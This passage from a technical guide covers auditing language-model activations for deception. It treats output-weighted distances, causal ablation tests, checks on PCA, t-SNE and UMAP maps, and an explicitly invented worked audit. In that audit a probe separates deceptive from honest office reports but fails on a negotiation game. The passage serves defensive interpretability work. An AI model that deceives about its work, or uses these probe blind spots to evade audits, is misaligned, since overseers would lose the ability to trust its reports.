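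### Weighting distances by their effect on the output

Effect on output is a further property that a map can keep or lose. Ordinary distance counts every direction in activation space equally, whereas an output-weighted distance counts a movement by how much it changes the model's predictions. Let $\delta$ be a small movement of the activation, $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token before it, and $p'$ those after it. Then

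$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

The matrix $J$ describes how fast each coordinate of the final layer changes with each coordinate of the activation. $H$, the Fisher information, measures how strongly movements in the final layer change the probabilities. Mathematicians call $G$ a pullback metric because it measures movements in an earlier layer by their effect on the output. The output-weighted length of the movement $\delta$ is $\sqrt{\delta^\top G \delta}$.

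Suppose a model will answer "yes" or "no", each with probability 0.5. One unit along the topic direction raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.02, and one unit along the honesty direction raises them by 2. With two possible answers, the output-weighted length is the change in log-odds times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes".

| Movement | Ordinary length | Change in log-odds | New probability of "yes" | Output-weighted length |
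|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units along topic | 10 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 1 unit along honesty | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 |

The topic movement is ten times as long as the honesty movement in ordinary distance, but a tenth as long when measured by its effect on the output. If responses varied by these amounts, PCA would put topic on the first axis, while an output-weighted map would put honesty there.

The weighting also depends on the starting point. If the model already gave "yes" a probability of 0.99, the honesty movement would have an output-weighted length of only 0.2. Two responses can therefore seem close because the model is confident, even if they differ along a direction that would matter in another context.

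A simpler alternative is to run PCA on the gradients of one chosen output, such as the log-odds of "yes". The auditor should not centre the gradients, since a gradient that is the same for every response would then disappear. In the example, the first component would point almost exactly along honesty. But gradients don't show whether the activations vary in a direction. In the tiny network, the gradient is (0, 2, 1), so gradient PCA gives most weight to the second number, which is always zero. Ordinary PCA gives equal weight to the first and third numbers, although the first has no effect. Weighting the differences between activations by the gradient leaves only the third number, which both varies and affects the output.

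*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) measures how unequal the directions are. In GPT-2 Small, the median effective number of directions in $G$ was between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or about eight directions. The Llama and Qwen figures come from an approximation that kept only 50 directions, so they could not have been higher than 50. These directions can differ from one context to another, so a map with two fixed axes may still miss many of them.

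To test whether the weighting helps, Wang and colleagues changed activations so that the models gave a different verb form the higher probability, such as "runs" instead of "run". Taking medians, ordinary distance disturbed unrelated predictions 1.3 times as much as the weighted distance did in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. The weighting had no significant advantage at the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models. Verb forms are much simpler than deception, so this is only weak evidence that the weighting would help an audit.

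In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) compared distances between prompts with changes in the model's output. They took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token. For Qwen3-0.6B, the change in next-token probabilities had a mean rank correlation of 0.21 with the ordinary distance between versions, and 0.84 with the output-weighted distance added up along a straight path between them. However, they measured distances between the prompts' input vectors, not between activations in later layers.

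The high correlation also required calculations at several points along the path. When Cavanagh and colleagues computed $G$ only at the original message in Qwen3-0.6B, it ranked the effects of the replacements about as well as ordinary distance did (0.22 against 0.21). They acknowledge that running the model on both prompts measures the change in output directly and with less computation. An auditor who only wants to know how much two predictions differ should therefore compare the predictions themselves. The weighting is more useful for finding which part of a difference between activations affects the output.

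To draw an output-weighted map, the auditor can average $G$ over the responses, multiply every activation by the square root of that average matrix, and run PCA on the results. This map covers only the next token, and a model that is preparing a lie for a later sentence may predict the same next token as an honest one. To cover later sentences, the auditor can take gradients of the difference in log-probability between a complete honest answer and a complete deceptive one.

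### What causal tests can establish

A causal test changes the activations while the model runs and measures what happens to its behaviour. For an axis $u$ of length one, the auditor can remove the variation along it by moving every activation to the average position $\bar{x}$ on that axis:

$$x' = x - \left[u \cdot (x - \bar{x})\right] u$$

The auditor can also add a multiple of $u$ to the activations, or patch in the position from another response. The test should include changes of the same size in random directions for comparison, since any large enough change can disrupt a model. It should also use prompts that the auditor did not use to find the axis. Potts considers generalisation to new cases the best defence against spurious results, because the structure that such methods find in random networks does not generalise meaningfully.

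| Result | What the auditor can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the variation changes the behaviour | On these prompts, the behaviour depends on something along this axis | What the axis represents, and whether other axes matter too |
| Removing the variation has no effect | On these prompts, the model can behave the same way without it | Whether the model uses it when nothing is removed, or on other prompts |
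| Adding to the axis changes the behaviour | The axis can influence the behaviour | Whether it does so in normal use |
| Adding to the axis has no effect | Changes of this size at this layer don't affect the behaviour | Whether larger changes or other layers would |

A positive result is more convincing if the change stays within the range of natural activations and leaves unrelated behaviour intact. Suppose a model stops lying about insider trading after an auditor removes the variation along a supposed deception axis. The change may have removed the tendency to deceive or left the model unable to follow the scenario. The auditor can check by asking the model factual questions about the scenario and testing whether it can still write a fictional character who lies.

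Negative results are harder to interpret because models often have more than one way to do the same thing. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier research in which normally inactive components took over after researchers disabled others. Boxo and colleagues found that deception also seems to occupy dozens of directions, so removing one may change little even if the model uses it. If removing all the directions an auditor knows about has no effect, the auditor can conclude that the model doesn't need them for the behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that it has no internal representation of deception.

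An axis that fails a causal test can still help rank responses, because ranking requires only a correlation between position and deception. For example, the components that improved Yoo and Skapars's probes help with ranking whether or not the model uses them. But if the model does not use the axis, changes in the model or its prompts can break the correlation without changing how the model deceives. The auditor should describe such an axis as a predictor of deception, not as its mechanism.

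## Checking a map and reporting it

A map can suggest what is happening inside a model, but an auditor needs other evidence to support a claim about it. De Bodt and colleagues defend this use of maps, comparing them with microscopes and telescopes and quoting the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". Maps also expose mistakes in the data, such as wrong labels and duplicated samples. Clustering attracts less criticism than maps do, although it also requires subjective choices and arguably distorts the data more, because it usually forces each point into one group. De Bodt and colleagues attribute this difference in criticism to the fact that pictures are convincing even when they mislead.

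This defence applies only to maps used to generate hypotheses. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, researchers often also use them to confirm ideas, in ways that may lead to bias or spurious interpretations. De Bodt and colleagues advise against basing definitive statements on a two-dimensional map or running classification or clustering on its coordinates, and they want researchers to test every hypothesis independently. In an audit, this means testing each hypothesis on responses that were not used to form it.

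### The checks in order

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Compute the chosen property in the full space | Patterns on the map that the activations don't have |
| 2. Score the map on the same property | Real patterns that the projection loses |
| 3. Refit on resampled and slightly changed data | Patterns that depend on a few responses or on noise |
| 4. Shuffle the labels and repeat all the fitting | Separation that the method would find in random labels |
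| 5. Test on held-out data from another source | Separation that comes from one dataset's format, topic or style |
| 6. Mark unreliable points on the plot | Single responses in misleading positions |

The auditor should choose the property before drawing anything. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever measure makes the map look best.

Resampling with replacement can put copies of the same example in both the training and held-out data, which lets a probe score well just by memorising. The auditor can prevent this by keeping all copies of an example on the same side of the split, or by drawing smaller samples without replacement.

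For the fourth check, suppose that $b$ of $m$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels. The P value is then

$$P = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

so 1,000 shuffles can't give a value below about 0.001. If the audit has no labels, the auditor can compare the map with maps of structureless data instead.

### Why high scores are not enough

A map can score well on the second check and still be useless. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) generated fake maps to show this in *Necessary but not Sufficient*. They trained one neural network to predict each point's score on a quality measure, and a second to place the points to maximize those predicted scores. They ran 480 experiments on six datasets, starting from maps made with four common methods, and scored the results on 17 measures.

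Many of the fakes scored about as well as the real maps, and some scored better. On images of handwritten digits, a map made with Isomap, which preserves distances along the graph of neighbours, had a trustworthiness of 0.76. The fake scored 0.91, although it showed no readable pattern. Machado and colleagues then ran a few steps of a graph-layout algorithm on the fakes, which made them look like ordinary maps. Some had rings or dumbbell shapes that do not exist in the data.

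The table compares a t-SNE map of another set of digits with a fake map designed to score well on continuity. Distance consistency is the share of points closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other class.

| Measure | t-SNE map | Fake map |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 0.962 | 0.916 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.967 | 0.926 |
| Correlation of distances | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Share of true neighbours kept | 0.486 | 0.343 |
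| Distance consistency | 0.948 | 0.604 |

An auditor who looked only at the first three rows would probably accept the fake. Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a map, but a high score doesn't show that its patterns are real. They recommend using several measures that respond to different faults. No single measure exposed every fake, but four often fell sharply: the last three in the table and the share of a point's neighbours that have its label. Two of these four need labels, so they can't help an auditor searching for unknown groups.

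Machado and colleagues think an ordinary program is unlikely to produce such a map by accident. But an auditor who tries hundreds of settings and keeps the highest-scoring map is running a weak version of the same search.

Standard measures also largely ignore empty space, which readers take for a gap between groups. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) propose a remedy in *Mind the Gaps*. Their Warping Index divides the map into triangles with a data point at each corner, then compares each triangle's area with that of the triangle the same three points form in the full space. If $A$ is the area in the full space and $\hat{A}$ the area on the map, each as a fraction of the largest triangle there, the distortion is

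$$q = \frac{\hat{A} - A}{\max(\hat{A}, A)}$$

A triangle with $\hat{A} = 0.8$ and $A = 0.2$ has a distortion of 0.75, which means the map has stretched it. The index is the average size of $q$, weighted by area on the map, so large empty regions count most.

Ros and colleagues tested the Warping Index on 3,000 points spread evenly over an almost flat square. t-SNE broke the square into clumps with gaps between them, yet its trustworthiness was 0.9999. The index was 0.7758 for t-SNE and 0.0010 for PCA. But it may be less informative for activations. On a dataset with 700 dimensions, a map with false holes scored 0.957 and a better one scored 0.897, so both looked very bad. Colouring the triangles by $q$ is probably more useful there, since it shows which gaps the method has stretched.

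### Why an expected group is missing

When a map doesn't show an expected group, either the group is not in the data or the method has lost it. UMAP and t-SNE first decide which points are neighbours and then lay them out, so the loss can happen at either step. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) compute two scores from the neighbour graph, before the layout step, to locate the problem.

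Precision is the share of a point's total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall measures whether the members of a group are connected. In its simplest version, if a point has $n_s$ neighbours with its own label, and $n_u$ points with that label can't be reached from it through links within the group, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_u}$$

Suppose a deceptive response has 10 deceptive neighbours. Its recall is 1 if links between deceptive responses connect it to all the other deceptive responses, and 0.5 if 10 of them can't be reached that way.

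If both scores are high but the map splits the group, the layout step caused the split. Van der Hoorn and colleagues found this in a UMAP map of 19,029 fibres from a brain scan, where one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. The split class had very high recall, and a second run with the same settings kept it in one piece. Low precision with few neighbours suggests that the problem is in the data. In recordings of six human activities, UMAP's graph had so many links between some of the activities that only about three clusters could appear. An auditor may find the same with "honest" and "deceptive", because a label that matters to people may not correspond to a cluster.

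Both scores also depend on the number of neighbours. Too few can leave a real group disconnected, while too many link it to everything around it, so the auditor should compute both scores for several neighbour counts.

### Refitting on slightly different data

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, change the data in three ways:

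- They resample the points with replacement, which imitates the luck of which responses an auditor happened to collect.
- They duplicate some points, choosing outliers most often, to find out how strongly a few unusual cases shape the map.
- They add a little random noise to every coordinate.

They repeat each change 10 times at several strengths. The largest are a 10% change in sample size, 10% duplicated outliers and noise of about 2% of the data's range. For t-SNE and UMAP they also use five random seeds, since part of the variation comes from the method itself. They score every map against the data that produced it, leaving out the duplicates. They track both the average over all points and the 10% of points whose scores vary most, because an average can hide damage to one region.

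High scores did not guarantee stable maps. t-SNE mostly scored higher than UMAP on trustworthiness and continuity across the five datasets. But on data from developing worm cells, the strongest noise pulled some separate paths together in the t-SNE map, and on blood cells, adding copies of outliers equal to 2% of the data scattered one cell type into another. PCA was even more fragile on the worm cells, where adding copies equal to 1% of the data left only one of several paths clearly visible. Duplicates are common in audits because models often repeat stock refusals almost word for word.

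Hasan and colleagues set no threshold for how much change is too much, because that depends on the task. A small shift in the overall layout hardly matters to an auditor who wants an overview, but it could invalidate a claim about which of two groups is closer to a third. Stability doesn't prove that a pattern is real. If prompt format causes two clusters, they will probably remain under all three kinds of change.

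### Finding the unreliable points

A score for the whole map doesn't identify the misplaced dots. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, calculate how far each dot would move if its activation changed slightly. To avoid running t-SNE again for every point, they hold all the other dots still. If $L_i(y; x)$ is the objective when response $i$ has activation $x$ and its dot is at $y$, the new position is

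$$f_i(x) = \arg\min_y L_i(y; x)$$

This works only if one point hardly affects the rest. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption on four datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, and the layout typically changed by 3% to 7% of its size. But the assumption can fail for a point that is a near neighbour of almost every other point, such as the one that hid two clusters in the experiment by Bergam and colleagues.

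The perturbation score shifts the activation by a chosen length $\lambda$ along each of the first three principal components, in both directions, and records the largest movement of the dot:

$$\max_{v \,\in\, \{\pm v_1, \pm v_2, \pm v_3\}} \left\| f_i(x_i + \lambda v) - y_i \right\|$$

This check detects points that lie between two clusters but that the map places firmly in one. In one test, Liu and colleagues moved a point in small steps from the centre of one group to the centre of an overlapping group. On the map, the point jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way.

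The singularity score measures how strongly a vanishingly small change affects a dot's position. It equals one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of $H_i$, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective at that position. This eigenvalue is the objective's curvature in its flattest direction. A push of 0.1 in that direction moves the dot by 0.05 if the curvature is 2, but by 10 if it is 0.01.

High singularity scores scattered across a map are a sign of false small clumps, usually because the perplexity is too low. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly. For 421 mouse stem cells, this method gave a perplexity of 25. An earlier tool, scDEED, gave a perplexity of 3, which produced many false clumps.

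The perturbation score can also reveal unfamiliar data. When Liu and colleagues mapped a classifier's activations for ordinary photographs together with pictures of textures, t-SNE put some of the textures inside clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In three such clusters, the score ranked textures above photographs with a mean AUROC of 0.75, which is high enough to be useful as a warning but too low for a detector. On a simulated rolled-up sheet that t-SNE split in two, the score marked the points along the split, whereas scDEED and a similar tool flagged most of the map.

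The choice of directions is a weakness when auditing for deception, because the first three principal components usually reflect topic or format. The score may therefore miss what happens when an activation moves towards deception. The auditor can add the probe direction to the search. The exact calculation took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for 5,000 points. Approximations and a rule that skips points in the middle of clusters cut this to about 40 minutes. The singularity scores took 16 seconds for all 5,000 points.

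PCA maps don't need either score, because an orthogonal projection never lengthens distances. The auditor should colour their dots by reconstruction error instead.

### A worked audit

This example audit and its numbers are invented. A model has carried out office tasks and reported on its work. An auditor has compared the reports with logs of what the model did and labelled 1,000 responses honest and 50 deceptive. All the responses use the same template. The auditor wants to know whether the activations for the two kinds of response are linearly separable. The auditor decides in advance to use activations from layer 16 and to average them over the tokens of each response, leaving out tokens with very long activation vectors.

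The auditor starts in the full activation space. They divide the tasks into five parts, train a probe on four, and use it to score the responses in the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. The held-out AUROC is 0.91, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.95. Token count alone gives an AUROC of 0.55, so response length doesn't explain the result.

The PCA plot doesn't separate deceptive responses from honest ones. The auditor draws the 50 deceptive responses last, so that honest ones can't cover them, and they are scattered throughout a single cloud. A linear classifier on the two coordinates has a held-out AUROC of 0.52. This is unsurprising because deception is rare here. If the probe scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the difference between the classes adds only about 16% to the variance along the probe axis.

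A UMAP map with 15 neighbours doesn't show the deceptive responses as a group either. Their mean precision in the neighbour graph is 0.06, compared with 0.05 expected by chance. The nearest neighbours of a deceptive response are almost all honest responses, so the layout step isn't the cause.

The auditor then plots the held-out probe score on the horizontal axis and the largest remaining component on the vertical axis. The two groups overlap, but the deceptive responses lie mostly to the right. The 80 responses farthest to the right include about 30 of the 50 deceptive ones.

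Across 20 refits, each on a random 90% of the tasks, the AUROC stays between 0.89 and 0.92, and adding a little noise hardly changes it. The auditor draws hollow dots for the responses that enter or leave the top 80 in some of these refits.

Next, the auditor shuffles the labels 1,000 times and repeats the whole procedure each time. The highest AUROC from the shuffled labels is 0.63, so the P value for the real result is about 0.001. For groups of this size, the AUROCs of random scores have a standard deviation of 0.042, so a maximum of about 0.63 or 0.64 is expected.

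The last test uses 200 honest and 40 deceptive responses from a negotiation game. The auditor trains one probe on all 1,050 office responses and applies it unchanged to the negotiation responses. The AUROC falls to 0.58. Random scores would give an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, so this result is consistent with chance.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At layer 16, honest and deceptive office reports are largely linearly separable | Supported | Held-out AUROC of 0.91, highest shuffled value 0.63 |
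| The PCA plot shows that the model represents them alike | Wrong | The difference lies outside the first two components |
| The probe can help choose which new office reports to read first | Supported | It ranked reports from tasks it had not trained on |
| The probe detects deception in general | Not supported | AUROC of 0.58 on the negotiation game |
| The model has no internal sign of deception in the game | Not supported | A different direction may separate those responses |
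| The model uses the probe direction when it deceives | Not tested | This needs a causal test |

The auditor also can't treat a low score as evidence of honesty, because even among the office reports, about 20 of the 50 deceptive ones score outside the top 80. The drop to 0.58 may mean that the probe learned something specific to office reports, such as vague wording about unfinished work, or that the model represents the two kinds of deception differently. Training a new probe on the game would show whether a probe can separate the game's honest responses from its deceptive ones. If it can, training another on both datasets would show whether one direction works for both.

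### What to report

De Bodt and colleagues give some advice on drawing the map. One unit should have the same length on both axes, because stretching one axis distorts the distances between points. Small or transparent dots and a random drawing order keep one group from hiding another. For continuous values, the colour scale should change evenly, so that equal steps in the data look equal.

They also ask authors to disclose how they explored the data, including the range of settings they tried, and to publish additional maps as supplements. An audit's supplements should include the maps that showed nothing. A reader who sees only the probe map from the worked example would not learn that PCA and UMAP missed the difference, and might trust those methods in the next audit.

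A report on a map should state:

- the model version, the layer, and the point within the layer where the auditor read the activations
- the tokens used, and whether the auditor averaged over them
- the preprocessing in order, including dropped tokens, centring, scaling, the distance measure and the number of principal components kept
- the number of responses with each label, where they came from, who or what assigned the labels, and how the auditor split the data
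- the projection method, with the software and its version
- the settings, how many others the auditor tried, and the reason for the final choice
- the random seeds and starting layout, and how much the map changed between runs
- the scores for the chosen property in the full space and on the map, with intervals, the range under shuffled labels and the result on data from another source
- the points that the checks marked as unreliable
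- the views that failed to show the pattern, and any layers or datasets where it disappeared
- the claim the map supports, in one sentence that names the model, layer and data, together with the closest broader claim that the evidence does not support
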